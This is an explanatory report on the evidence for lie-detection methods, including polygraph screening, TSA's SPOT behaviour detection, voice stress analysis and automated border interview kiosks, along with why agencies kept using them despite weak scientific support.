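The problem is much smaller when the lie is common. If 1 in 10 job applicants lies about past drug use, a test with an A of 0.80 that catches 80 percent of the liars will flag about 4 truthful applicants for each liar. A flag is still a poor reason to reject someone, and a truthful applicant who is rejected loses the job. But mistakes about applicants usually harm an agency less than mistakes about staff, because it can often hire another applicant, while a replacement for an employee may need years to learn the same skills.

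### Screening as a first step

The best argument for screening is that an agency can use the polygraph, which is fairly cheap, to decide whom to investigate in detail, without treating a failed test as proof of lying. This is correct in principle. Doctors screen for breast cancer with mammograms, knowing that most positive results are false alarms, and then use biopsies to find out who has the disease.

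In a multi-step design of this kind, only people who fail one test go on to the next. The National Research Council explained that if the tests make their errors independently, their sensitivities multiply, and so do their false positive rates. In its example of 10,000 employees, the strict test fails 8 spies and about 1,600 loyal staff. If all of them took a second, independent test of the same accuracy, about 6 spies and 260 loyal staff would fail both. A single test with its threshold set to catch about 6 spies would fail about 700 loyal staff.

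Repeating the polygraph would probably help much less than this, because its errors are unlikely to be independent. A loyal employee who dreads the question about espionage may well dread it again the next day. A follow-up test should therefore, like a biopsy, use different evidence and be more accurate, but the National Research Council knew of no such test.

A detailed investigation could replace it, but the agency would still have to choose how strict to make the test. The strict test would require about 1,600 investigations to find 8 of the 10 spies. The lenient test would require only about 40, but it would miss 8 of the spies. Investigations can also harm innocent people. The CIA once had several hundred officers who were in practice suspended, sometimes for years, because their polygraph results were unresolved.

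Another option is to screen people by some other method first, so that those who take the polygraph are more likely to be guilty. If this raised the base rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a test with an A of 0.90 and a strict threshold would produce 21 false alarms per spy instead of 208. Selecting the staff with the most sensitive access would not raise the base rate unless they were also more likely to be spies. In 2002, a commission led by William Webster, a former FBI director, recommended that the FBI test only those who could pose the greatest risk, and claimed that this would minimise the risk of false alarms. The National Research Council replied that testing fewer people reduces the total number of false alarms but not the risk to each truthful person tested.

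In 2003, the case for multi-step screening rested on an analogy with medicine. The National Research Council found no serious studies of it, and no research on whether the polygraph works better early or late in the sequence or whether adding it to background checks and interviews improves detection. Security officials told the council that the polygraph uncovered far more disqualifying conduct than background checks did, but people's admissions could account for this even if the charts were worthless. The council also found no agency with written standards for combining polygraph results with other evidence.

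The council saw more promise in screening a group already under some suspicion, such as the hundreds of people US forces detained in Afghanistan in late 2001. A sizable share of them might have belonged to al-Qaeda, so the base rate would have been far higher than among laboratory staff. Interrogators had no single event to ask about, but they could have used a concealed information test on the layout of training camps, which few outsiders would know. Translation problems, however, could have made the results less reliable.

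## Why did governments keep the polygraph after their own scientists found it weak?

Scientific advisers warned the US government about polygraph screening twice. In 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the evidence did not establish that screening was valid, and the National Research Council reached a harsher conclusion in 2003. Yet the Defense Department gave 24,206 polygraph tests in 2011, up from 11,566 about a decade earlier, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group. Neither figure includes the National Security Agency or the National Reconnaissance Office, which gave about 19,000 tests in 2011. Congress barred most private employers from polygraph screening in 1988 but exempted the government.

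Agencies had several reasons to keep testing, and few of them required the test to be accurate.

### What people admit

Agencies value the polygraph largely for what people tell the examiner. In 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment found that the National Security Agency officials who decided on clearances cared more about admissions than about test results. The Defense Department counted 3,903 admissions of misconduct in 2010–11, according to an internal study described by the Federation of American Scientists. The misconduct ranged from minor security lapses and undisclosed foreign contacts to serious crimes, and the department said that in most cases it would not otherwise have found out. According to an earlier Defense Department report, security staff had already interviewed and investigated all the people who revealed something significant in a counterintelligence test, without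 discovering it.

These admissions are useful, but most are not evidence that the machine detects lies. Someone who expects the polygraph to expose a secret has a reason to reveal it beforehand, whether or not the machine works. The National Research Council argued that an admission supports the test's validity only if the chart has already correctly marked a lie, the examiner has asked about that reaction, and the person then admits to the matter that the question covered. If an employee reacts to a question about leaking secrets and then admits an unreported foreign contact, the chart marked the wrong answer as a lie. The council knew of no data on how many real admissions meet these conditions.

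Psychologists use the term *bogus pipeline* for an inert machine that people believe is a lie detector, such as the dummy machine in the 1978 experiment with students. The National Research Council found no evidence that a real polygraph draws more admissions than a bogus one. It also had no direct evidence that the two draw equally many, because nobody had measured the polygraph's effect on admissions in real tests. The council suggested comparing real examinations with bogus ones, without telling the examiner or the person tested that the readings might be fake.

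An agency that relies on admissions has little incentive to run that experiment. The machine works only on people who believe in it, so the council expected evidence against its validity to make it less useful in the long run. The council compared the polygraph to older rituals for exposing liars, such as immersing them in water. In those rituals, too, an official with secret training used a procedure that people believed to be almost infallible, and some people confessed. This belief can also do harm, because it can produce false confessions and officials may come to share it.

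### Britain's tests of released offenders

The strongest case for the polygraph's usefulness comes from British probation work, because researchers there had a comparison group. The Offender Management Act 2007 lets the authorities in England and Wales require polygraph tests of serious sex offenders who leave prison on licence, which means supervised release with conditions. The government tried this in the Midlands from 2009 to 2011 and extended it across England and Wales in 2014. Two 2021 laws added people convicted of terrorism and, initially as a pilot, of domestic abuse. Offenders can't be sent back to prison just for failing a test, but they may be sent back for what they admit.

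A team led by the psychologist Theresa Gannon evaluated the Midlands pilot for the Ministry of Justice and published its findings in 2012. The team studied more than 600 sex offenders, about half of whom had to take polygraph tests. The others had ordinary supervision. Probation officers reported that roughly three-quarters of the tested offenders disclosed something relevant to their treatment, supervision or risk, compared with about half of the others.

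Probation is a better setting for the polygraph than a search for spies. Many offenders on licence have something to disclose, such as contact with children, so the proportion of people hiding something is much higher. A probation officer can also respond to a worrying result with closer supervision, whereas a security agency may end someone's career.

Critics of such testing answer that more disclosures do not show that the machine works. The tested offenders had an extra session with a trained interviewer who asked them directly about breaking their conditions. Some of the extra disclosures may have come from the interview, and others from the offenders' belief in the machine. To separate these effects, researchers would need one group that had the same interview without a machine and another that had it with a fake one. Offenders were also not randomly assigned to be tested or not, and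 the evaluation did not establish whether testing reduced reoffending.

The critics are right about the limits of the figures, but this only partly undermines the policy. If the aim is to get information from offenders, polygraph sessions seem to work better than ordinary supervision alone. But the figures do not justify trusting an individual pass or fail, and an officer who relaxes supervision after a pass is relying on the part of the test with the weakest support. The figures are also a poor guide to terrorist offenders, a much smaller group who may have different reasons for staying silent.

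### Deterrence

A polygraph programme can also deter people who fear being caught, even if it never catches anyone. The National Research Council heard many anecdotes about this. In one, Soviet handlers told John Walker, a US Navy officer who spied for Moscow, to refuse any promotion to a post that required a polygraph test, and to retire if the Navy insisted. The story suggests that the test kept a spy out of some posts, but Walker still did a great deal of damage in posts that didn't require it.

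The council found no direct research on whether polygraph testing deters anyone, but thought it plausible that it does, because people are more careful when they expect to be caught and punished. By the same reasoning, random tests should deter more than tests at fixed intervals, as unpredictable speed traps do. The US armed forces saw less drug use after they introduced frequent random drug tests.

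Testing may also put off skilled applicants and drive away good employees, because they fear it will wrongly flag them as liars. It works best at deterring liars without putting off honest people when everyone believes it is accurate, since liars then expect to fail and honest people expect to pass.

A lenient threshold can also weaken deterrence because, as the National Research Council pointed out, testing would deter far fewer people if it became widely known that nobody failed. To avoid this, an agency can keep its threshold secret, or investigate a fair number of people and eventually clear nearly all of them. But a lenient test still misses most of the spies it fails to deter, and trained spies are probably among the hardest people to deter.

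### Mistakes that nobody could count

No US agency could show how often its screening tests were right. The National Research Council asked federal agencies at what point in the session people had made their admissions, but the agencies did not record this. The council also found no stable agreement, between agencies or within any of them, on what a screening test was supposed to detect.

Without such agreement, almost any outcome can look like a success. For example, examiners at the Department of Energy seemed to count the 85 staff who had reacted strongly and then admitted minor breaches as correct results. But if the test was meant to detect minor breaches, it missed everyone who had committed one and passed, and the examiners did not seem to count those people. Officials repeatedly told the council that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed at least one minor breach.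 The council suggested taking some of the people who had passed and interrogating them as if they had failed. Many of them might have made similar admissions.

The most serious mistake, passing a spy, is also the hardest to see, because the spy looks like a loyal employee until other evidence turns up. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists wrote in *The Polygraph vs. National Security* that it was hard to recall when screening had last uncovered a spy, though spies who had passed came easily to mind. His observation counts against screening, but it does not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many spies remain undiscovered.

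Managers hear about every admission but seldom learn that a particular verdict was wrong, because loyal employees who fail can rarely prove that they were telling the truth, and protesting can be risky. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Defense Department may test such employees repeatedly until it resolves the issue, or restrict their access to secrets in the meantime. Aftergood argued that the government penalised people who challenged its polygraph policy, and described how Alan Zelicoff, a physician and expert on biological weapons, was driven to resign as a senior scientist at Sandia National Laboratories.

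### Examiners, speed and blame

The people best placed to study the polygraph often had a stake in it. The Defense Department's Polygraph Institute ran much of the government's research on the technique while also training examiners and promoting its use. The National Research Council praised the institute for sending its work to scientific journals and seeking outside advice, but concluded that it had a conflict of interest. Researchers there had little reason to look for evidence against the polygraph or in favour of a rival method.

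The council described examiners as a subculture with its own schools, professional societies, jargon and secrets. Some of the secrecy is practical, because a suspect who knows how the test works may be able to beat it, but secrecy also makes the work harder for outsiders to check. The council recommended giving much of the research to organisations that neither used lie detectors nor trained people to use them. In 2003 Congress paid for a $500,000 study and asked which federal agencies were best suited to support such research. In their report, the National Science Foundation and the White House science office did not answer the question.

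The polygraph is also quick. A test takes an afternoon, while a background investigation can take months. The National Research Council learned that some agencies gave new recruits full access to secrets after they passed the polygraph but before their background checks were complete. Faster interim clearances were one of three official reasons the Department of Energy started polygraph screening. An agency that stopped testing would have to make its recruits wait or find another way to justify giving them early access.

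Officials also have to consider who will take the blame if something goes wrong. A minister who abolishes the test can be blamed for that decision if a spy later comes to light, whereas an agency that keeps the test can say it took every precaution, even if a spy passes. Nobody has measured how much this influences officials, but it fits with governments' tendency to expand testing after scandals.

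Most counterintelligence work is secret, so it does little to reassure the public, but a politician can announce a new round of polygraph tests. The National Research Council thought calls for more testing were partly meant to reassure people, although it knew of no evidence on whether they did. *The Limits of the Polygraph*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, linked the spread of testing to a growing belief, especially after the September 2001 attacks, that technology could identify dangerous people before they acted.

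### How the Department of Energy changed course

The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, is the main example of an agency that cut back its polygraph screening after the scientific review. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) gives the history.

In 1998 intelligence reports suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from US laboratories. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born US citizen who worked at Los Alamos. The Department of Energy gave Lee a polygraph test that year, and experts disagreed about what the charts showed. Prosecutors brought 59 charges against Lee over his handling of classified information, but none for espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one.

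Until March 1999, the department had used the polygraph only to investigate specific events. It then began to screen staff and quickly expanded its plans.

| Date | Decision | Staff to be tested |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | The department starts screening | About 800 |
| August 1999 | The department proposes to include more contractors | 3,000 |
| Autumn 1999 | Congress makes screening compulsory by law | 13,000 |
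| December 1999 | Energy Secretary Bill Richardson says a smaller programme is enough | 800 |
| 2000 | Congress adds staff with access to certain intelligence | Not stated |
| April 2003 | Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposes to keep screening | More than 20,000 |
| September 2003 | Deputy Secretary Kyle McSlarrow recommends a sharp cut | About 4,500 |
| 2006 | A new rule ends most screening without a specific cause | 2,000 to 2,500 |

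Congress kept expanding the Department of Energy's polygraph programme even after the official in charge said that testing 800 people would be enough. Staff at the department's laboratories objected throughout. In 2001 Congress partly changed its mind and ordered the department to design a new programme that took account of the National Research Council's review, which was then under way.

In April 2003, Abraham first responded to the review by keeping the existing programme. He argued that it already followed the council's advice, because the department used a failed test only to trigger further investigation and never as the sole basis for a decision about someone's job. This did not resolve the council's objection that screening would either flag too many loyal employees or miss too many spies.

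Two senators on the committee that oversaw the department raised the council's objection. Jeff Bingaman warned of a false sense of confidence, and Pete Domenici, the committee's chairman, called the system an affront. By September, McSlarrow was recommending that the number of people tested be cut to about 4,500, and the department went further after a public consultation.

The 2006 rule allowed a test if a counterintelligence review had found possible grounds for suspicion, such as secret contacts with a foreign power, or if there was a specific incident to investigate. It also required examiners to record every session on video. But it did not end screening completely. The department could still select staff for random tests, which McSlarrow had defended by citing the council's own remarks on deterrence, and it had to test employees whose work involved another agency that required the polygraph.

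### Why other agencies did not follow

Congress had ordered the Department of Energy to respond to the review. The National Research Council said its conclusions probably applied wherever spies were very rare and mistakes had very serious consequences, but it had no power to make other agencies act on them.

The department's staff were also unusually hard to test against their will, because many were leading scientists who could judge the evidence themselves and find work elsewhere. In 2000 an expert panel working for the House intelligence committee reported that laboratory staff had a "very negative" attitude to the polygraph. The panel considered the test essential and treated this attitude as a problem. But if admissions and deterrence depend on belief in the machine, the polygraph was probably less useful at the laboratories than almost anywhere else. The scientists also had political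 allies in both senators from New Mexico, which is home to Los Alamos and Sandia's main site.

Screening was also new at the department, so fewer careers and routines depended on it than at the intelligence agencies, which had used it for decades. The CIA defended its programme by citing classified research, which the Office of Technology Assessment did not review in 1983. Intelligence staff are also less free to protest in public than scientists at a national laboratory.

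This explanation is inferred from a single case, and we can't tell which of these factors mattered most. By contrast, the Defense Department increased its counterintelligence screening in 2008 and, for the first time, hired outside contractors to carry it out, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also decided to issue hand-held lie detectors to troops in Afghanistan. Stephen Fienberg, who had led the National Research Council's review, called this "a mockery of what we advocated".

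### The Pentagon's search for leakers

US officials have often turned to the polygraph after leaks to the press. During Ronald Reagan's presidency, the Pentagon tested 25 people to find out who had described a high-level budget meeting to reporters. *25 Take Lie Tests as Pentagon Seeks Disclosure Source*, a press report from the time, said the tests had not identified the source and that officials had little hope of finding the person. In March 1983, Reagan told agencies to change their rules so they could require polygraph tests in leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

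The Pentagon began another round of polygraph tests in spring 2025. Those tested included Admiral Christopher Grady, the second most senior officer in the armed forces. According to Salon (2025), which cited The Washington Post, the testing stopped after Patrick Weaver, a senior adviser, complained to the White House that he was being unfairly targeted. Few employees who object to a polygraph test can appeal to the White House. There was no final report. That autumn, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described a draft plan for random polygraph tests at the Pentagon, which nobody had yet approved.

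A larger inquiry followed in summer 2026, after news organisations published classified details about US stocks of advanced weapons. According to The New Region's *Top US military officials face lie-detectors in leak hunt* (2026), the New York Times reported that the Pentagon was requiring about 50 members of the Joint Staff, which plans for and advises the country's most senior officers, to take polygraph tests. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026) reported that several dozen officials were tested, including some of the highest-ranking in the armed forces and some from Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did not take a test.

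Two of CBS News' sources said nobody had failed the questions about leaking. The Pentagon declined to comment on the inquiry, so there is no official account of the results.

In theory, the polygraph was better suited to this inquiry than to routine screening. Examiners could ask about a known event, and very few people had access to the information. If one of 50 people tested was the leaker, the base rate was 2 percent, many times higher than the likely rate of spying in a large workforce.

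But a round of tests that nobody fails is weak evidence that nobody lied. In the National Research Council's model, a test with an accuracy index (A) of 0.90 and a strict threshold fails 16 percent of truthful people, so the chance that 50 truthful people would all pass is only about 1 in 6,000. A lenient threshold fails about 0.4 percent of truthful people, which raises that chance to about 82 percent, but it also passes four out of five liars. If the sources were right, the examiners probably used a lenient threshold or accepted innocent explanations for some strong reactions. Either way, a leaker would have had a good chance of passing.

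Officials may have used the tests to deter leaks as well as to find their source. George Maschke, a former army interrogator who failed an FBI polygraph test and founded a website opposing the technique, told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that officials had used polygraphs since the 1990s to scare people out of talking to reporters. Schneid wrote in Time that the 2026 tests showed how far the Pentagon would go to stop leaks (*What the Pentagon's Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed*, 2026). Brian O'Neill, who spent 27 years at the CIA, was wary of the certainty such tests can seem to offer. The headline of O'Neill's *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026) called them "more theater than fact".

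Nobody can say how many leaks the tests prevented, but unnamed officials still told both CBS News and The New York Times about the tests.

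## Did reading behaviour or voices work better than the polygraph?

A polygraph test takes hours, and the examiner has to attach sensors to someone who agrees to sit still, so it can't be used to screen an airport queue or a telephone call. In the 2000s, US and British agencies tried to detect lies or hostile intent without attaching sensors, either by having officers watch people's behaviour or by using software to analyse their voices. Neither method was as accurate as the polygraph is in laboratory tests about a known event.

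### Scoring passengers at US airports

In October 2003, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, began testing a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). It drew on the methods of the Israeli airline El Al. The theory was that people planning an attack would show signs of stress, fear or deception.

Two officers watched the security queue and chatted briefly with people in it. They gave a passenger points for behaviour or appearance that differed from what was normal at that checkpoint. The officers learned 94 signs to look for, and TSA said they needed less than 30 seconds to observe an average passenger. TSA kept the full list secret, but a later version included how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open. If the points passed a threshold, the officers searched the passenger and asked casual questions,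 which took 13 minutes on average. If the points passed a second threshold, or the officers found something such as a forged document, they called the police.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010) criticised TSA for introducing SPOT nationwide before checking that it had a scientific basis. An early pilot had tested only whether airports could run the programme. By 2012 about 3,000 officers were working at 176 airports, and TSA had spent about $900 million on SPOT since 2007.

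A second review, GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013), cited four meta-analyses of lie detection research, which combined the results of more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years. People who judged from behaviour whether someone was lying were right about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the bell-curve model, 54 percent correct at a balanced threshold corresponds to an accuracy index (A) of about 0.56. The median for laboratory polygraph tests was 0.86.

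One of the meta-analyses found that people trained in fields such as law enforcement were no better at spotting lies than anyone else. The best-known signs, such as fidgeting, shifting posture and avoiding eye contact, were only weakly related to lying. Another review found that in experiments liars moved their hands and feet less, although many people expect them to move more.

The Department of Homeland Security, which runs TSA, objected that this research did not reflect conditions in an airport. GAO replied that some of the studies involved high stakes, including a police interview with an accused murderer. GAO also found one small 2010 study of a similar programme at another country's airports. Passengers whom officers picked for their behaviour were more likely to be sent for further questioning than passengers picked at random. But the two groups also differed in their physical attributes.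 When the researchers compared the first group with passengers who matched them physically, both were equally likely to be sent for questioning. The researchers concluded that profiling explained the first result better than behaviour did.

### The government's own test of SPOT

The Department of Homeland Security published its own validation study in April 2011. The study compared 23,265 passengers whom officers at 43 airports had selected using SPOT with 71,589 supposedly selected at random. The department reported that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to find a high-risk passenger, depending on the measure. Passengers counted as high-risk if they had forged documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item, or if the police arrested them, even if they had no connection to terrorism.

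GAO found that the comparison was unfair. The same officers selected and screened both groups, so they knew which passengers were supposed to be suspicious and may have searched the others less carefully. The points system also made the SPOT group more likely to be referred to the police, and only passengers referred to the police could be arrested. Suppose a passenger needs 10 points to be searched and 15 to be referred to the police (the numbers are invented). Someone selected using SPOT needs at most 5 more points during the search, while someone selected at random may need all 15.

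Everyone the police arrested in the random group had forged documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item. Most arrests in the SPOT group were for other reasons, such as outstanding warrants, drunkenness or disorderly conduct.

The random selection was not very random either. At one airport, officers called out whatever number came to mind, such as "seven", and stopped the seventh passenger. Local managers exempted some types of passenger because they thought it unreasonable to search them. Officers also collected 61 percent of the random sample between July and September 2010, but only 33 percent of the SPOT sample. The mix of people who fly changes with the season, so this difference could have distorted the comparison.

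Another part of the study examined records of about 248,000 SPOT searches and reported that 14 of 41 signs were associated with high-risk passengers. When GAO analysed the same data, it found 18 such signs, but also 20 that were more common among passengers who turned out not to be high-risk. The study had not reported any signs of the second kind. Neither count is reliable, because the database let officers enter no more than eight behaviours per passenger and had few checks for errors.

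The programme's everyday results were also poor. At 49 airports over two years, officers selected about 61,000 passengers for a search and referred about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or one for every 167 searches. TSA asked other agencies to check 50 to 60 cases for links to terrorism, but rarely if ever heard what they found.

The officers also applied the signs inconsistently. Over two years, some selected nobody, while others selected as many as 26 passengers per 160 hours of work. The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than anything else GAO examined. TSA suggested that differences between airports, such as their kinds of passengers, might be responsible, but it could not supply the data to check this. Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that colleagues could interpret some signs differently.

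Five of the 25 said they had seen colleagues select people because of their race, national origin or appearance. TSA fired a manager at Newark airport after an internal investigation concluded that the manager had told officers to profile passengers. Nobody could say how common profiling was, because the SPOT database had no field for race.

### TSA's defence and the end of SPOT

The Department of Homeland Security rejected GAO's advice to limit spending on SPOT until scientific evidence supported it. The department argued that removing one layer of airport security could weaken the others. It also said SPOT looked for fear and stress and did not specifically try to identify liars or terrorists. This was a weak defence, because TSA's own strategic plan required behaviour detection to be dedicated to finding people who intended to do harm, and many harmless passengers are anxious at airports.

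The department also relied on a review from the research organisation RAND. In *Using Behavioral Indicators to Help Detect Potential Violent Acts*, Davis, Perry and colleagues (2013) concluded that behavioural indicators could be useful as part of a larger system for detecting attacks. But they used the term much more broadly than TSA did. Lord (2013) told Congress in *Aviation Security* that the review's indicators included mobile phone tracking and online activity. The review also covered fleeting facial expressions, which take hours of work to identify in a few seconds of video. Davis and colleagues said they could not judge whether SPOT worked, because information about it was not public.

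In March 2015, Congress held back $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency produced evidence for its behavioural signs. TSA cut the list from 94 signs to 36, and later gave GAO 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) sorted the sources as follows.

| Type of source | Number |
|---|---|
| News articles, opinion pieces, police and industry presentations, and screenshots of medical websites | 137 |
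| Publications that described other people's research | 21 |
| Original research that did not meet accepted standards | 5 |
| Sound research that did not support the sign TSA cited it for | 12 |
| Valid evidence | 3 |

The three valid sources supported 8 of the 36 signs, leaving 28 without valid evidence. In another review that year, GAO noted that TSA had data on how well its baggage screening and explosives-detection dogs worked, but none on its behaviour detection.

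A TSA spokesman responded that the agency "remains steadfast in the effectiveness of behavior detection", according to The Fiscal Times' *TSA Agents Ferreting Out Terrorists May Be Flying Blind*. But TSA ended the separate programme in the 2017 financial year and moved about 2,660 officers to ordinary screening, where passenger numbers were growing. TSA officials told GAO that its recommendation was one of several reasons for earlier cuts in officer numbers. Some behaviour detection may have continued, because GAO kept advising TSA to limit spending on it.

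With both SPOT and polygraph screening at the Department of Energy, scientific criticism alone did not persuade the agency, and Congress had to demand a response. SPOT was probably easier to end because its officers could move to other work that TSA needed.

### Voice stress analysis in an Oklahoma jail

Police forces wanted a cheaper and quicker alternative to the polygraph that could also work on recordings and telephone calls, and voice stress analysis seemed to offer one. Its supporters say that lying causes stress, which tightens the muscles of the larynx and alters tiny tremors in the voice, at 8 to 14 vibrations a second. The best-known program of this type is the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA). A rival, Layered Voice Analysis (LVA), examines the whole range of sounds in speech, where its sellers say brain activity leaves traces. *Quest for Truth* (Keller-McNulty, 2008), a report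 by the scientific advisory panel JASON for the Pentagon, found no published scientific support for either theory.

Many police forces bought the programs anyway. CVSA's manufacturer said that more than 1,400 US police departments used it. They had spent about $16 million, an average of $11,500 each for equipment and training, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008).

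Sellers could dismiss unfavourable laboratory results by arguing that volunteers with nothing to lose feel no stress. The institute, the research arm of the US Justice Department, therefore paid for a test in a jail. Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues (2007), in *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting*, interviewed 319 men in Oklahoma County within 24 hours of their arrival. They asked each man whether he had used marijuana in the past 30 days, or cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine or PCP in the past 72 hours. They checked the answers with a urine test. Both companies had approved the questions.

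Across the five drugs, the programs flagged an average of 15 percent of the false answers and 8.5 percent of the truthful ones. The National Institute of Justice put their overall accuracy at about 50 percent, the same as tossing a coin.

Damphousse and colleagues also compared the interviewers' readings of the programs' output with those of experts who trained users of the programs. The interviewers had taken the usual week of training. The table combines the answers about all five drugs.

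| Program and reader | False answers flagged | Truthful answers flagged | Truthful answers flagged for each lie caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSA, interviewers | 20% | 10% | 4.9 |
| CVSA, expert | 19% | 27% | 14.6 |
| LVA, interviewers | 15% | 5% | 3.2 |
| LVA, experts | 4% | 7% | 15.0 |

The experts were more likely to flag a truthful answer than a lie. The interviewers did somewhat better, but they had met the men, which may have influenced how they read the output. Each row covers only 36 to 81 lies, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The CVSA expert gave no verdict on about half of the recordings because of problems with the signal.

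If the programs measured something real, trained readers should mostly agree about what the output shows. Damphousse and colleagues expected a correlation above 0.80 between the experts' and interviewers' readings, but the correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.52, depending on the program and the drug.

The interviewers using CVSA judged 83 percent of the answers correctly, a figure a seller could cite, but they would have got 90 percent right by never flagging anyone.

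Testing in a jail was more realistic than testing in a laboratory, but it only partly addressed the sellers' objection about stakes, because a man who lied to a researcher about drugs probably had less to lose than a suspect who lies to a detective. Still, the burden of proof is on the sellers, and they had no comparable study showing that the programs work when the stakes are higher.

The programs did seem to make people lie less often. The interviewers had told the men that a computer would detect false answers. Of the 215 men who tested positive for a drug, 14 percent denied using any. In a 2003 survey at the same jail, without voice analysis, 40 percent of the 122 men who tested positive had denied it. This fits the bogus pipeline effect seen with dummy lie detectors.

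The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers did not randomly assign men to be interviewed with or without the software. The two groups were interviewed in different years, and the earlier interviews lasted 20 minutes instead of 5. The difference also varied by drug. Among marijuana users, 11 percent lied about their use with the software and 33 percent without it. Among cocaine users, 46 percent lied with the software and 52 percent without it.

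An agency that wants only this effect doesn't need to buy the software. Keller-McNulty and the JASON panel said that a cardboard box covered in aluminium foil would be far cheaper and could still convince people that a lie detector was present.

Voice stress analysis remained in use after the jail study. Criminal Legal News reported in 2025 that CVSA's manufacturer had sold machines and training to thousands of police departments. California's prison system had kept using the program to undermine prisoners' complaints against staff, even though the manufacturer had acknowledged that the program had limited ability to detect lies.

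### Checking benefit claims by telephone

Britain tried voice analysis on people claiming welfare benefits. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began pilots in late 2007 and ran a larger trial until the end of 2009. The software analysed short pieces of callers' speech for signs of stress when they phoned about benefits such as housing support. The government had presented the plan as a way to get tough on fraud.

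The trials cost £2.16 million, and the evaluation covered 45,000 calls, according to The Irish Times' *UK drops lie detector plans for welfare cheats*. Only 5 of the 23 pilots were successful. Three of the nine local authorities that used the software on new claims said it identified risky callers without too many false alarms. Of the twelve that used it to review existing claims, only one considered that a success. The department dropped the plan and said the software was not very good value for money.

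This is weaker evidence than the jail study, because there was no equivalent of a urine test to show who had lied on each call. But the department decided against buying more of the software, even though it had good reason to want it to work.

Two Swedish researchers, Anders Eriksson and Francisco Lacerda, had warned about the technology in 2007. They found no scientific support for the claims of its Israeli manufacturer, Nemesysco, and placed the software "at the astrology end of the validity spectrum". After Nemesysco's founder complained, the journal's publisher removed their article from its website.

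### Sensing intent from a distance

JASON's 2008 report covered more than voices. The Pentagon had asked whether any combination of sensors, observation and interviews could reveal that someone in a crowd intended to do harm. The panel concluded that detecting intent was "simply not feasible today", even when the observer and the person being observed shared a culture.

Many of the proposed sensors had not even been shown to measure the body accurately from a distance. One system bounced a laser off a person's neck to detect their heartbeat from one or two metres away. In the experiments, the volunteers lay still with reflectors stuck to their skin, which travellers would not do. The researchers also used an electrocardiogram to find each heartbeat in the laser signal and then checked the laser against the same electrocardiogram, so the close match between the two was little evidence that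 the laser was accurate.

A thermal camera can detect small changes in skin temperature around the eyes, and one study reported that it could tell liars from truth-tellers with 87 percent accuracy. Keller-McNulty and the panel found that the study's original measurements had classified only 56 percent of 39 people correctly. The researchers then filtered the data, which changed the verdict on 14 people, and 13 of those changes were corrections. The researchers did not explain why the filter was necessary or give enough detail for anyone to check it. If researchers choose a filter after seeing who lied, they can make a method look accurate when it would fail on new people.

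The panel also examined the interviewing method behind SPOT. Its inventor believed that an innocent person becomes tense when an officer approaches but relaxes during a friendly chat, while someone planning an attack becomes more and more tense. The evidence was anecdotal. Officers pointed to people who had behaved oddly and turned out to be guilty of something, but most of them had drugs or outstanding warrants. The method could be counterproductive, because the attackers who stand out are likely to be the least professional, and officers who concentrate on them may miss the more dangerous ones.

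Meanwhile, the Department of Homeland Security was combining several of these methods in a portable screening unit, under a project called Future Attribute Screening Technologies. The unit was to monitor heart rate, breathing, eye movements, sweating, facial temperature, video and voice. JASON liked that engineers could add new sensors as researchers proved they worked, but found little or no such proof for any of these seven measures. Even a computer that read facial expressions perfectly would identify only an emotion, and nobody had shown how to infer a plan from one. Border agencies later tested automated systems based on similar ideas.

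JASON suggested ways to test such tools properly. An airport could randomly assign travellers to a new screening method or the usual one, and count how many smugglers each caught. Smugglers know that they are lying, and there are enough of them for a meaningful comparison. To test whether tools could detect hostile intent, the panel proposed hiding sensors in US convenience stores, which had about 40,000 robberies a year. Analysts who did not know what had happened would try to pick out the robbers from the recordings.

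The report was unclassified, but the Pentagon refused to release it when Steven Aftergood requested a copy in 2010. At the time, TSA was asking for money to hire several hundred more SPOT officers. GAO's auditors cited the report in 2013, but the public could not read it until February 2021, when the Pentagon released it with minor deletions after a ten-year appeal. Aftergood (2021) recounted this in an article also called *Quest for Truth*.

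## What did the automated border interviews show?

A border is a good place to test a lie detector, because customs officers can search a traveller's bag and find out who lied. The JASON panel had suggested such a trial with smugglers. The developers of the two best-documented automated border interviews, AVATAR in the United States and iBorderCtrl in the European Union, tested them mostly on volunteers who acted out a lie. When the systems interviewed real travellers, the developers had no independent way of knowing who was telling the truth.

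### The AVATAR kiosk

AVATAR (Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real Time) is a kiosk much like an airport check-in machine. An animated face on its screen asks the traveller questions while a microphone, cameras and an eye tracker record the response. An officer then sees the answers on a tablet, with suspicious ones marked in colour. Researchers at the University of Arizona led the work, and the Department of Homeland Security paid for it.

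The developers had a sensible reason for using an animated interviewer, which is that it asks everyone the same questions in the same tone. Human officers get tired, ask questions in different ways and may be friendly to one traveller and brusque with the next, and travellers react to all of this. AVATAR also compares each answer with the traveller's other answers, so that someone who is nervous throughout should not look like a liar. But as with the polygraph, this comparison can't correct for fear of one particular question, such as "Have you ever used illegal drugs?"

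### Mock bombs and false visas

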